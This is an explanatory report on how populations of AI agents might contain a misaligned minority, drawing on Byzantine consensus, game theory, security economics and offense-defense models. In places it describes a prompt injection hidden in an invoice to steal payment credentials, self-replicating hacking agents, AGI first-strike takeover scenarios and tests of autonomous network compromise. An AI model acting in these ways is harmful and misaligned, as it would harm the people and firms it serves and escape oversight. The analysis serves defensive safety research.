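# Robustness of agent ecosystems containing a minority of misaligned agents

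## What it means for a population to contain its misaligned members

An AI agent is a software system that pursues a goal with little supervision on behalf of a person or organisation, called its principal. It might, for example, search for goods, negotiate and pay. As more people and firms deploy agents, the agents increasingly deal with one another in groups that nobody fully controls. Most members of such a group may be aligned, meaning that they pursue what their principals want and follow the rules that apply to them. A few may be misaligned, meaning that they persistently pursue ends their principals would reject, whether by design, through flawed training or because an attacker has taken them over. A population contains its misaligned members if the aligned majority and the rules of interaction together keep those few from doing serious harm. Work on this problem comes from distributed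 computing, game theory, network science, evolutionary biology and AI safety.

A population might consist of 100 purchasing agents, each buying supplies for a different firm. The agents also vote on which supplier gets a pooled order, exchange warnings about sellers who cheat, and send each other quotes and invoices. If five of the agents are misaligned, those five could swing the vote to a supplier that never delivers. They could read everyone's warnings and post none, until the other 95 see no reason to go on posting. Or one of them could send an invoice with hidden instructions that lead other agents to hand over their firms' payment credentials.

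The aligned majority might prevail by detecting misaligned agents and ignoring or excluding them, by sanctioning them so that they no longer gain from deviating, or by outcompeting them so that owners and trading partners move to the aligned agents. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025), a survey of how groups of agents fail, treats detection as the precondition for avoiding or sanctioning an agent.

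The example is close to existing practice. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulated market in which customers' agents search for restaurants and contractors, exchange messages with the businesses' agents, receive proposals and pay. Every model tested strongly favoured the first proposal it received, which gave response speed a 10- to 30-fold advantage over quality. A seller's agent could therefore exploit such buyers by answering quickly, without lying. In September 2026, a group of global banks warned that agents shopping for consumers could expose card details and weaken payment security (Revell, *Banks warn AI shopping agents could increase risk of scams, fraud*, 2026). Detection is of limited use here without a remedy. Google's Agent Payments Protocol records the information each participant saw, which helps in a dispute, but according to Fortune's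 *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (2026), it does not help an owner whose agent has bought something the owner never approved.

### Misalignment when agents serve different principals

When agents have a hundred different owners, they can't all be judged against one set of wishes. Hammond and colleagues define alignment as acting according to the values and preferences of one's own principal. By that definition, an agent that drives a hard bargain against you on its principal's behalf is aligned. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out how the company wants its model Claude to behave, states that when Claude negotiates for one person against another person's agent, it should be honest and considerate towards the other side without representing that side's interests. Claude should also treat instructions from the other agent as information rather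 than commands, and may become suspicious if that agent turns out to be adversarial. A purchasing agent is therefore misaligned if it overpays in return for a hidden favour from the seller, but not if it keeps a discount for its own firm.

An agent that faithfully serves a fraudster does what its principal wants, but the other 99 agents still have good reason to contain it. The wider term "deviant" therefore covers any agent that breaks the group's rules, whether or not its principal approves.

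Aligned agents can also cause harm, which containing misaligned agents would not prevent. Hammond and colleagues give the example of an assistant that reserves a table at every restaurant in town within minutes so that its user can choose later and cancel the rest. Each such assistant serves its user well, but together they make the booking system useless. Hammond and colleagues also describe a 2024 test in which language models managed a shared fishery, pasture or pollution limit. None of the models was a saboteur, but the best ones kept the resource from collapsing in only 54 per cent of cases.

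Kierans, Ghosh and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Misalignment Between Agents*, measure misalignment within a population as the probability that two randomly drawn agents hold incompatible goals in a given area of activity, weighted by how much the two care about that area. In one example, a customer, a retailer and the retailer's recommender system score 0.09 for groceries, where all three gain from a quick and familiar order. They score 0.42 for household goods, where the customer wants to avoid impulse purchases and the recommender pushes up the value of the basket. These scores are only illustrative, because Kierans and colleagues chose the inputs themselves and did not measure a real shop.

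Such a score is a poor measure of containment because it is an average. If five of the hundred purchasing agents hold a goal in total conflict with the goal of the other 95, the formula gives 2 × 95 × 5 / (100 × 99), or about 0.096. That is almost the same as the figure for the grocery case, where everyone disagrees slightly and nobody is dangerous.

### Broken, compromised, selfish and hostile agents

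Agents break rules for different reasons, and which remedy can work depends largely on the reason. *BAR Fault Tolerance for Cooperative Services* (Aiyer, Alvisi and colleagues, 2005) separates broken nodes from selfish ones in computer networks that no central authority runs. A node may be broken through malfunction, misconfiguration, a security breach or malice. For AI agents, it helps to divide the broken group further, which makes four cases.

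A broken agent misreads a unit and orders a thousand pallets instead of a thousand boxes. It gains nothing and hides nothing, and its owner will repair it after noticing the error. A compromised agent worked properly until an attacker took control of it, perhaps through a poisoned tool or a document it read. Hammond and colleagues call agents "vulnerable extensions of their principals" for this reason. Its owner can repair it too, but the attacker can take the same route into other agents, so the number of deviants may not stay at five. A selfish agent reads the warnings but posts none because posting takes effort, and it will start as soon as posting benefits it. A hostile agent pursues the harm itself, or something the harm brings, and will give up ordinary gains to get it. The four can look identical from outside, because a false report that a seller is reliable could come from any of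 them.

Distributed computing usually treats broken, compromised and hostile agents as a single worst case, the Byzantine agent, which may behave in any way, including lying differently to different partners. Its counterpart, the honest agent, follows the prescribed protocol but need not be aligned in any wider sense. Using one worst case is convenient because a defence that withstands arbitrary behaviour also withstands every particular fault. But the defence needs a fault budget, the largest number *f* of faulty agents out of *n* for which its guarantee holds. Aiyer and colleagues argue that selfishness makes any such bound untenable where every member could gain by cheating. All 100 purchasing agents would save effort by posting no warnings, so neither a budget of five nor one of thirty could be relied on.

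Assuming that every member is selfish and calculating is no better, because a design that relies on self-interest may be open to arbitrary disruption by a single broken node that acts against its own interest. Aiyer and colleagues therefore allow for both a limited number of Byzantine members and any number of selfish ones.

### The four parts of a containment claim

A claim that a population contains its misaligned members can be checked only if it specifies who belongs to the population, how many members may be misaligned, what those members can do, and what is protected from them.

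The backup service that Aiyer and colleagues built, in which members store copies of each other's files, specifies all four: membership, numbers, powers and the properties protected. A trusted authority decides who may join, and each member has one cryptographic identity. The intended users were 30 co-workers, 500 students in a dormitory and 50 non-profit organisations. In a group of *n* members, at most (*n* − 2)/3 may be Byzantine, or 32 out of 100, and all the others may be selfish. Selfish members who collude count towards that limit. Byzantine members may crash, lose or alter data, send false messages and coordinate with each other, but they cannot forge signatures. The service protects safety, meaning that the group never settles on a wrong or inconsistent outcome, and liveness, meaning that it eventually reaches an outcome. The part that keeps members' records consistent stays safe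 however long messages take to arrive, but stays live only while they arrive reasonably promptly.

Much depends on the first two parts, and both may fail in open markets. If an attacker can register as many purchasing agents as it likes, a limit of 32 in 100 gives little protection. The deviants may also multiply on their own. *Ecology of AI Agents* (2026) models misaligned agents that break into computers and install more agents there. When the agents work together, their collective hacking ability rises with their number. Below a critical population they die out, and above it they grow rapidly, even though no individual agent has become more capable. Containment in this model means keeping the number of misaligned agents below that threshold, rather than tolerating a fixed share of them.

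The last part, what the arrangement protects, is the easiest to overlook. It may be a correct decision, continued cooperation or the absence of catastrophe, and success at one is weak evidence of success at the others. Classical agreement protocols tolerate Byzantine members up to just under one third, so the five misaligned purchasing agents cannot corrupt the vote as long as the other 95 follow the protocol. If the 95 instead form their opinions by watching each other, five might be enough to corrupt it. *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (2026) reports that for some pairs of opposed opinions, fewer than 10 per cent of adversarial agents can tip populations of 50 or more. The two results are compatible because a protocol fixes what an honest agent does with the messages it receives, whereas a conforming agent, though aligned when alone, can be swayed by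 others. Neither result applies to the invoice with hidden instructions, where one agent can do the damage without winning any vote.

Whether a population counts as containing its misaligned members can depend on the goal chosen, even within a single experiment. Magistrali and Shani (2026), in *Aligned Alone, Misaligned Together*, had groups of twelve language-model monitors decide whether to escalate or dismiss a security alert, and replaced six monitors in each group with agents that always dismissed. They counted a group as captured if at least three quarters of its honest members dismissed for three consecutive rounds. After the adversaries were gone, the remaining monitors' average behaviour returned to the range forecast for a group without adversaries, so by that standard the groups recovered. But all four groups were later captured again, at least temporarily, which would matter to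 anyone whose alert came up in those rounds.

### Games and equilibria

Selfish agents keep to a rule only while it benefits them, so whether cooperation continues is a question for game theory. Suppose two purchasing agents can each check a seller and pass the result to the other. Checking lowers the sender's payoff by 1 and raises the receiver's by 4. The first number in each cell is agent A's payoff, and the second is agent B's.

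| | B shares | B withholds |
|---|---|---|
| **A shares** | 3, 3 | −1, 4 |
| **A withholds** | 4, −1 | 0, 0 |

Whatever B does, A gains 1 by withholding (4 instead of 3, or 0 instead of −1), and the same holds for B. Both therefore withhold and get 0, although each could have had 3, which makes this a prisoner's dilemma.

Mutual withholding is the game's only Nash equilibrium. Abraham, Alvisi and Halpern (2011), in *Distributed Computing Meets Game Theory*, define this as a set of strategies, one for each player, in which no player can do better by changing strategy alone, even knowing the others' strategies. An equilibrium need not be good for anyone, and it is stable only in the sense that no player gains by deviating alone. In a bargaining game that Abraham and colleagues describe, everyone gets 2 if all players stay. A player who goes home gets 1, and a player who stays after someone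 has left gets 0. Staying is an equilibrium, and no coalition of any size can gain by leaving, since 2 is the highest payoff available. But if one player out of a hundred goes home because of a software fault, the other 99 get nothing.

The public goods game extends the dilemma to a group. Suppose each of the 100 agents can put 1 unit of effort into a shared list of dishonest sellers, the list is worth five times the total effort put in, and all 100 benefit equally whether or not they contributed. If everyone contributes, each has a net gain of 4. But a unit of effort returns only 0.05 to the agent that makes it, so each agent does better by withholding, and in the Nash equilibrium nobody contributes. If only the five misaligned agents withhold, they gain 4.75 each and the other 95 gain 3.75. The direct loss is only 0.25 per contributor. The larger danger is that the 95 respond by withholding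 too, which would reduce everyone's gain to zero.

Real groups do not always unravel in this way. Abraham and colleagues recount that almost 70 per cent of users of the file-sharing network Gnutella shared no files, and the top 1 per cent of sharing hosts supplied nearly half of all responses, yet some people kept sharing.

In a repeated game, the same players face the same choice each round, which can help sustain cooperation because each can respond to what the others did before. How much this matters depends on the discount factor δ, a number between 0 and 1 that gives the value today of one unit of payoff in the next round. Suppose each agent in the table shares until the other withholds, then withholds forever. Continued sharing is worth 3 + 3δ + 3δ² + … = 3/(1 − δ), while withholding brings 4 now and nothing afterwards. Sharing is at least as good when 3/(1 − δ) ≥ 4, or δ ≥ 1/4. For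 players this patient, mutual sharing is a Nash equilibrium, though mutual withholding remains one too.

The threat of losing future trade deters selfish agents because they weigh payoffs. It does not deter a broken agent. A hostile agent may be a commitment type, the game theory term for a player who always takes the same action regardless of payoff. An agent that can get everything it wants from one transaction acts as if δ were 0, so the prospect of later rounds does not deter it either.

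## When one deviant agent is enough to cause disaster

An agent that no threat deters may still do little harm if the other agents' work makes up for it. Whether their work can do so depends on how individual contributions combine to determine the group's safety. Economists traditionally assumed that the supply of a public good was the sum of what people contributed. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, set out two other rules. Under the weakest-link rule, the group gets only the smallest individual contribution, as when each person is responsible for one link of a chain. Under the best-shot rule, it gets only the largest.

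Varian's *System Reliability and Free Riding* applies these rules to computer security and illustrates them with the defence of a city. If the builders' work on a wall adds up, the city's safety depends on their total effort. If attackers can get over the wall at its lowest point, only the least diligent builder matters. If the city has several walls and only the highest one counts, one good builder is enough.

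The hundred purchasing agents face all of these situations at once. Suppose each aligned agent puts 1 unit of effort into each task below, and the five misaligned agents put in none.

| Rule | Task | Safety if all 100 work | Safety if five do nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total effort (sum) | Posting warnings about dishonest sellers | 100 | 95 |
| Weakest link (minimum) | Guarding a password that all 100 hold | 1 | 0 |
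| Best shot (maximum) | Finding a flaw in the payment software they share | 1 | 1 |

Because of the five idle agents, the group loses a twentieth of its warnings and all of its password security, but it loses no protection from the search for software flaws, since one competent searcher is enough to protect everyone.

### Who does the work

In Varian's model, each agent chooses an effort *x*, which costs it *c* per unit, and gains *v* if the system works. Its expected payoff is *Pv* − *cx*, where *P* is the probability that the system works. *P* rises with the group's effort, at a diminishing rate.

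Under the total-effort rule, the agent with the highest benefit-cost ratio does all the work. It stops when another unit of effort would cost it more than it gains, and by then more effort isn't worthwhile for any other agent either. Total effort is too low for the group because the working agent ignores what the others would gain from more. The best-shot rule gives the same result. Under the weakest-link rule, effort above the lowest level achieves nothing, so no agent does more than the least willing one, whose benefit-cost ratio limits the reliability of the whole system.

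If effort is harder for some agents than for others, a larger group makes a total-effort system more reliable, because the group is more likely to include someone for whom effort is very easy. But it makes a weakest-link system less reliable, because the group is also more likely to include someone for whom effort is very hard.

The weakest-link rule discourages selfish agents from shirking, because an agent that shirks suffers from the failure it causes. Theory therefore predicts the least free riding under this rule and the most under best shot, and the experiments in Harrison and Hirshleifer's *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods* (1989) strongly confirmed this. But this incentive does not work on a hostile agent, which wants the system to fail. Its presence also removes everyone else's reason to make an effort, since nothing they do can raise the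 minimum. Varian's legal remedy for weakest-link systems is a negligence rule, which makes anyone who falls short of a standard of care pay for the damage, but this too deters only agents that mind paying.

### The chance that at least one agent acts

As an illustration, suppose 1,000 agents each have enough access to cause a disaster alone, and each has an independent 1 in 10,000 chance of doing so in a given year. The chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.9999^1000, or about 9.5 per cent, in one year and about 63 per cent over ten years. A first year without a disaster would be weak evidence of safety, because even at these odds the chance of such a year is about 90 per cent.

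The result is very different if several agents must act in the same year:

| Agents needed to cause the disaster | Chance per year |
|---|---|
| 1 | 9.5% |
| 2 | 0.5% |
| 3 | 0.015% |
| 334 (a third of the population) | less than 1 in 10^1000 |

The last figure is negligible only if the agents act independently, and copies of one model with a shared flaw might not. Still, requiring two agents instead of one cuts the risk about twentyfold, which is why large payments may need a second signature.

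When a single agent can cause a disaster, each agent must be safer as the number of agents grows. To keep the yearly risk of disaster below 1 per cent, each of 1,000 agents must have a yearly chance of causing one below about 1 in 100,000. With a million agents, that limit falls to about 1 in 100 million.

### How well-meaning agents can produce the same result

An agent can cause disaster without being misaligned. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) considers groups in which every member wants what is best for all and any member can take some action alone. If members judge the action's value independently and with some error, the member who overrates it most determines whether it is taken. For example, many people in Australia could have introduced wild rabbits in 1859. One landowner, Thomas Austin, imported a dozen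 or two for hunting, and their descendants destroyed large areas of farmland.

In the model, *N* agents consider an action whose true value is *V*\*. Each agent estimates the value as *V*\* plus an independent random error, and acts if the estimate is positive. If *F* is the cumulative distribution of the errors, a single agent takes a harmful action with probability *p* = 1 − *F*(−*V*\*). The probability that at least one agent does is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*, or 1 − *F*(−*V*\*)^*N*. This is the same at-least-one calculation as before, applied to honest mistakes instead of malice.

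If agents' errors in estimating an action's value are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and the true value is −1, one agent will wrongly judge the action worthwhile about 16 per cent of the time. The chance that at least one agent acts rises to about 50 per cent with four agents and 97 per cent with twenty. The same problem arises if any of the hundred purchasing agents can freeze the group's payment account when it suspects fraud. If a mistaken freeze has a value of −3, a single agent would misjudge it only about once in 740 cases, but at least one of the hundred would do so about 13 per cent of the time.

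Bostrom and colleagues show that aligned agents can correct for this by acting only when their estimates are well above zero, with a larger margin when more agents could act. If the true values of possible actions also follow a normal distribution, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the best threshold is 0.54 for two agents and 1 for four. A majority vote does better still. For five agents and an action worth −1, requiring three to agree cuts the chance of a mistake from about 58 per cent, when any one can act, to about 3 per cent.

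However, these remedies depend on every agent choosing to defer. Bostrom and colleagues themselves describe five nations able to alter the climate, four of which agree to abide by a vote while the fifth plans to go ahead whatever the result. A misaligned agent is like the fifth nation. A vote can contain it only if it is technically unable to act without the others' approval, for instance because freezing the payment account requires three digital signatures.

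Such locks also stop a lone agent that is right. Bostrom and colleagues concede that much of what people now regard as progress came from mavericks whom their contemporaries opposed, and they discuss Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers about the Vietnam War. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* rejects their principle because of this record. Bostrom and colleagues reply that past societies may have discouraged independent action so strongly that the curse pushed them closer to the right amount of it. The historical record is therefore a poor guide for software agents, which may have no comparable reluctance to act alone.

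### The lone attacker and the better-resourced majority

The argument that one misaligned agent is enough to cause disaster assumes that destruction is easier than protection and that the attacker moves first. *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* combines these premises in a scenario about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of what people can do. Many people own AGIs that obey them and can improve themselves. Sooner or later, one owner orders an AGI to hide, build up its abilities and strike. Whoever attacks first probably wins, and the strike may be so decisive that nobody can punish it later. The AGI in this scenario obeys a vicious person, but one that pursued the same end on its own would pose the same problem.

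The essay concedes that a handful of AGIs under a few governments might avoid disaster for a time, as nine nuclear powers have so far. It also cites a more careful version of the argument by Eli Tyre, in which the conclusion holds only if the decisive technology favours either the attacker or the more intelligent side, and someone can develop it cheaply or quietly.

However, an aligned majority would normally have more computing power, money and legitimate access than the deviants. It could find and repair weaknesses before anyone exploited them, notice preparations for an attack, and restore what an attack damaged. Varian models a simple contest in which a system's chance of survival depends on the defender's effort minus the attacker's. The outcome depends on each side's cost per unit of effort divided by what it stands to gain. If the defender's ratio is lower, the attacker gives up and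 the defender does just enough to deter it. If the attacker's ratio is lower, the attacker keeps attacking and the defender has to work at full capacity.

By this reasoning, a majority wins if defence takes few enough resources relative to the stakes, and its numbers help only to the extent that its members pool their efforts. If ninety-five agents each guard only their own systems, the attacker can choose the easiest target. An agent that places a very high value on the damage is also hard to deter, because even a large effort is small relative to that value.

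### Whether attack stays cheaper as both sides invest more

The claim that destruction takes fewer resources than protection assumes that the balance between them is fixed. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, argue that it changes with the amount that both sides invest. One of their models concerns software flaws that an attacker has found and the defender has not. If the attacker finds *A* of a system's *N* flaws and the defender finds and repairs *D* of them, both at random, the attacker can expect to have *A*(*N* − *D*)/*N* usable flaws.

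With ten flaws and equal investment, the expected number of usable flaws first rises and then falls. The last column below gives the chance that the attacker has at least one usable flaw, if each side finds exactly the number shown.

| Flaws that each side finds, out of 10 | Expected usable flaws | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 90% |
| 5 | 2.5 | 99.6% |
| 9 | 0.9 | 90% |
| 10 | 0 | 0% |

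When both sides invest little in finding flaws, they mostly find different ones, which helps the attacker. As their investment grows, the defender eventually finds nearly all the flaws, leaving the attacker few to exploit. Garfinkel and Dafoe find the same pattern in a model of ground invasion, where the defending army leaves gaps in its line until it is large enough to cover the whole border.

If a single flaw can bring down a system, though, the last column matters more than the average. With equal investment, the attacker has at least a 90 per cent chance until the defence is complete. But if a better-resourced majority finds nine flaws and a lone attacker finds one, the attacker's chance is only 10 per cent. So the majority's advantage in resources can be decisive even before it has found every flaw, provided it spends those resources on the same systems the deviant attacks.

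The pattern holds only if the defender can cover every point of attack and full coverage of a point stops an attack there. Garfinkel and Dafoe doubt that missile defence meets the first condition. Interceptors sometimes miss and can get in each other's way, so if both sides double their missiles, expected hits double too. Garfinkel and Dafoe leave pathogen attacks to future work. Even for software, the model assumes that nobody introduces new flaws in the meantime, so in practice defenders have to repair flaws faster than developers create them. Defenders would benefit if automated tools led both sides to the same flaws.

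Recent figures suggest that defenders are repairing many more software flaws than before. *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reports that large technology companies now fix hundreds of flaws in a single update, and that the project maintaining the widely used Linux operating system repaired more than a thousand in one month. Nobody knows how many flaws remain, so we cannot tell from these figures how close defenders are to fixing them all.

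A repair also protects only those who install it. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, reported that by late November 2026 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre had seen a "marked rise" since September in attacks that used AI. The attacks involved no new weaknesses and were succeeding against organisations that had neglected basic precautions, as the weakest-link rule would lead one to expect.

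### Whether the attacker moves first

Garfinkel and Dafoe deliberately set aside the advantage of striking first. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein put timing at the centre of their draft paper on the "polarity problem", the question of whether one superintelligent AI or several will shape the future. In their simplest model the first powerful AI prepares an attack on the second, which prepares a defence. The second starts later by some lag. The attack succeeds if

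attack time < lag + defence time.

The defender therefore has to make up for its late start as well as prepare. Suppose the lag averages 60 days, the attack 6 days and the defence 3 days, with small random variation. The attack then almost always succeeds. If the lag averages 15 days and the attack 30 days, with the same defence time, the attack succeeds about 0.3 per cent of the time.

But the AI with the head start need not be the misaligned one. If the leading AI defends and a later one attacks, the attack succeeds only if attack time + lag < defence time. With the first set of averages, the left side is 66 days and the right side is 3, so the attack fails. If five of a hundred agents are misaligned and chance alone decides which agent gets ahead, the leader is misaligned only 5 per cent of the time. Whether the attacker moves first therefore depends partly on who builds the most capable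 systems and how carefully they build them.

Having more agents also makes attack less attractive in this model. An AI that wants sole control must defeat every rival, and one that is unsure whether it is ahead risks being attacked while it prepares. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein conclude that both considerations push agents towards defence. This is consistent with the at-least-one calculation, in which every additional agent adds to the danger, because the two concern different harms. A large population protects well against takeover but poorly against any catastrophe that needs only one breach. Suppose an attacker faces twenty defenders, each of which independently has a 90 per cent chance of holding out. The chance that all twenty fall is 1 in 10^20, while the chance that at least one falls is about 88 per cent.

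Some of the model's assumptions favour the attacker and others the defender. An attack permanently disables any rival without a defence. A completed defence stops all later attacks, which no real security team can guarantee. The AIs also cannot bargain. An AI that loses nothing if its attack fails will attack if it has any chance of success.

### What the 2026 tests of autonomous hacking measured

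Recent tests provide direct evidence of what one agent can do to a computer network. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute, describes tests on a simulated company network with strong security controls and no deliberately planted way in. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra compromised the network without human help in every completed run, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never did. In April 2026, the best result on a smaller, weakly defended network was 3 successes in 10 attempts, by Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview.

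The institute switched off the models' safeguards against hacking, so the results show what a compromised or misaligned copy might be able to do, rather than what the public versions will do on request. According to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), the fastest of GPT-6.2 Astra's 12 runs took 5 hours 18 minutes and used about $50 of computing, though a setup error gave the model a head start.

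No security team was watching the network for intrusions, so nobody could cut off the attacker's access or repair a weakness during the attack. The tests are strong evidence that a single agent can cheaply get through static defences. They don't show whether a majority that detects intrusions and responds within five hours could stop it.

The time defenders have to prepare depends on how soon such abilities spread beyond the companies that first develop them. In the AI Security Institute's 2025 evaluations, models that anyone can download were 6 to 10 months behind the leading ones in hacking ability, and later tests found a smaller gap. The institute warned that these findings might not apply to the most recent advances. If they do, defenders with early access to the strongest models have some months to find and repair weaknesses before agents that no developer can monitor or switch off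 are able to exploit them.

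## Agreement among agents when some of them lie

A rule that several agents must approve a payment works only if the honest agents agree on how the vote went. Byzantine agents can prevent this by telling different partners different things. Suppose the 95 aligned purchasing agents split 48 to 47 between supplier X and supplier Y. The five misaligned agents tell half of the aligned agents that they vote for X, and the other half that they vote for Y. The first half correctly count 53 votes to 47 for X and pay X, while the other half correctly count 52 to 48 for Y and pay Y.

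Engineers met this problem in the 1970s while designing SIFT, an aircraft-control computer whose processors had to agree on clock times, sensor readings and the results of diagnostic tests. Pease, Shostak and Lamport recount in *Reaching Agreement in the Presence of Faults* (1980) that the designers at first assumed simple majority votes would be enough, and only gradually realised they were not. The three researchers proved that *n* processors can agree despite *f* faulty ones if *n* ≥ 3*f* + 1, and that no procedure can guarantee agreement with fewer processors.

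Lamport, Shostak and Pease (1982), in *The Byzantine Generals Problem*, gave the problem its usual form. A commander sends an order to several lieutenants, and any of them, including the commander, may be a traitor. A solution has to meet two conditions:

- All loyal lieutenants obey the same order.
- If the commander is loyal, they obey the order that the commander sent.

To hold a vote, the agents take turns as commander, each sending its own vote as the order. The honest agents then all have the same list of votes and apply the same counting rule to it.

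### Why three agents cannot cope with one liar

Suppose agent A sends an order, either "buy" or "wait", to B and C, which then tell each other what they received. B might face either of these situations:

| Who lies | A tells B | A tells C | C tells B |
|---|---|---|---|
| C | buy | buy | "A told me to wait" |
| A | buy | wait | "A told me to wait" |

B receives the same two messages whether A or C is the liar, so it cannot tell the two situations apart. When C is the liar, A is honest, and B has to follow A's instruction to buy. B therefore also has to buy when A is the liar. By the same argument, an honest C that receives "wait" from A has to wait, whatever B reports. So when A lies by telling B to buy and C to wait, B buys and C waits, although both are honest and followed the rules.

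Pease and colleagues proved that even unlimited further rounds of messages would not help. A liar can keep its story consistent for as long as the others keep asking. The intuition, which Roughgarden (2021) gives in lecture notes, is that an honest agent may be able to work out that one of the other two is lying, but not which, since either could be framing the other.

The result for three agents extends to larger groups. If a procedure let 99 agents agree despite 33 liars, three agents could run it among themselves, each playing the parts of 33 of the 99. If one of the three lied, at most 33 of the parts would be liars, so the three would still agree. But three agents can't reach agreement when one of them lies, so no such procedure exists for 99 agents with 33 liars, though one does exist for 100 agents with 33 liars.

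The same limit also applies when agents need only agree approximately. Lamport and colleagues find this for generals who must attack within ten minutes of one another, and it would hold for purchasing agents that had to settle on roughly the same price.

### How four agents can

A simple procedure works with a fourth agent, D. A sends its order to B, C and D. Each of them tells the other two what it received, then follows the majority of the three reports it has, or waits if there is no majority.

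If D is the liar and A ordered "buy", B receives "buy" from both A and C, and an unreliable report from D. The majority is "buy", and C reaches the same result. If A is the liar, it might send "buy" to B, "wait" to C and "buy" to D. B, C and D then report truthfully to each other, so each of them holds two "buys" and one "wait", and all three buy. They agree even though A's orders were inconsistent, and they don't have to identify the liar.

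The procedure needs *f* + 1 rounds to withstand *f* liars, because agents have to pass on reports of reports, and the number of messages grows very quickly with *f*. For 100 agents with up to five liars, settling a single order can take up to 99 × 98 × 97 × 96 × 95 × 94 messages, or about 800 billion, by Lamport and colleagues' formula. Combining messages reduces the number, and later protocols avoid such growth altogether.

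### Groups that must overlap

Many later protocols rely on quorums, which are groups large enough to settle a decision. Suppose *n* = 3*f* + 1. An agent cannot wait to hear from everyone, because *f* agents may never answer. It can safely wait for 2*f* + 1. Two groups of that size contain 4*f* + 2 places between them, but there are only 3*f* + 1 agents to fill them, so they share at least

(4*f* + 2) − (3*f* + 1) = *f* + 1

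members. At most *f* of these are Byzantine, so at least one is honest. An honest agent endorses only one of two conflicting proposals, and therefore the two proposals cannot both win the support of a quorum.

For the hundred purchasing agents, a quorum is 67. Any two quorums share at least 34 agents, and at most 33 of those can be liars. With 99 agents and 33 liars, an agent could wait for no more than 66 answers. Two groups of 66 might share only 33 members, all of them liars that endorsed both suppliers.

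Castro and Liskov (1999), in *Practical Byzantine Fault Tolerance*, used quorums to run a file server on several machines at once. A leader gives each request a number and sends it to the other machines. The machines tell one another which request they have accepted under that number. Once a machine sees that a quorum has accepted the same request, it announces that it is ready to commit, and carries out the request after a quorum has made the same announcement. This second exchange preserves the order of requests if the machines replace a leader that seems to have failed. The user accepts a result when *f* + 1 machines return it, since at least one of them must be honest.

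The system ran only 3 per cent slower than a standard file server that had no copies. But the one-third limit assumes that faults are independent. Castro and Liskov suggest giving each machine different software and a different administrator to make independence more likely.

### What signatures and time limits change

The argument against three agents depends on C's ability to invent an order that A never gave. Digital signatures remove that ability. If A signs its orders, C cannot show B a signed "wait" when A ordered "buy". If A signs a "buy" for B and a "wait" for C, B and C exchange the orders, see A's signature on both, and fall back on the same default. Lamport and colleagues prove that signatures make agreement possible with any number of liars, provided messages arrive within a known time.

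That result covers agreement among the honest agents themselves. If the group must also be able to prove its decision to outsiders, fewer than half of the agents may be Byzantine, according to the distributed-computing blog Decentralized Thoughts (2021). A supplier that took no part in the vote would need such a proof, because a lying majority could otherwise vouch for any result. Voting by computing power is another way past the one-third limit, because it prevents a liar from easily impersonating many honest agents (Decentralized Thoughts, 2019).

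Time limits tell an agent when to stop waiting. Without any limit on delays, agents cannot tell whether one that has gone quiet has crashed or is just slow. Fischer, Lynch and Paterson (1985), in *Impossibility of Distributed Consensus with One Faulty Process*, proved that in this situation no deterministic procedure can guarantee a decision if a single agent might crash, even when no agent lies.

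The proof by Fischer and colleagues has two steps. First, they show that at least one starting position leaves both results possible. If the agents' initial votes always settled the result, one could change a set of votes that leads to "buy" into a set that leads to "wait", one agent at a time, and at some point a single agent's vote would tip the result. But if that agent crashed before sending anything, the others couldn't know its vote, so they would have to reach the same decision either way. Second, they show that from any such undecided position, messages can arrive in an order that leads to another undecided position. This can continue forever, even if every message eventually arrives.

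Such unlucky timing need not occur in practice, and Fischer and colleagues do not conclude that agreement is hopeless. One way around the result is to let agents make some choices at random, so that they eventually decide with probability 1. Another is to assume a little more about timing. Dwork, Lynch and Stockmeyer (1988), in *Consensus in the Presence of Partial Synchrony*, assume that messages may be late or lost for a while, but that from some unknown moment on they arrive within a fixed time. Their protocols never produce conflicting decisions (safety), even while messages are late or lost, and they reach a decision (liveness) after messages start arriving on time.

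This separation is useful against an attacker. Castro and Liskov point out that slowing down an honest machine is generally easier than taking it over. If a system treats every late machine as faulty and expels it, an attacker can remove honest members until the group has more liars than it can tolerate. If the system's safety does not depend on timing, the attacker can only delay it.

The drawback is that signatures no longer raise the limit above one third. Decentralized Thoughts (2019) explains why by dividing the agents into three equal groups, A, B and C, where B consists of liars and messages between A and C are slow. B tells A that it supports buying and tells C that it supports waiting. A and C each have to decide without hearing from the other, which might have crashed, so A buys and C waits. If B signed its messages, A and C could prove that B had lied once they compared them, but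 by then both would have acted.

For a group of 100, the largest tolerable number of Byzantine agents is therefore:

| Message delays | Without signatures | With signatures |
|---|---|---|
| Within a known limit | 33 | Any number, or 49 if the group must prove its decision |
| Within a limit only after some unknown time | 33 | 33 |
| No limit, no random choices | 0 | 0 |
| No limit, random choices allowed | 33 | 33 |

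Agents that belong to different firms and communicate over the internet can rarely count on a known limit on message delay. For them, it is safer to assume that agreement requires fewer than one third of the agents to be liars. This figure also assumes that every agent can contact every other, which is not true of agents with limited contacts.

### Agreement on a bad decision

None of these guarantees ensures a good decision. Lamport and colleagues want to prevent a small number of traitors from causing the loyal generals to adopt a bad plan, but they do not try to define "bad". They argue instead that under majority voting, a few traitors can change the result only if the loyal generals were almost evenly divided, in which case neither option could be called bad.

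With five liars among the hundred purchasing agents, "almost evenly divided" means a split of 49 to 46 or closer among the honest 95. The argument is reasonable if all the honest agents have sound information and differ only in how they weigh it. It is much weaker if the 46 favour a fraudulent supplier because they have read its fake reviews. The protocol then makes all the honest agents accept that supplier.

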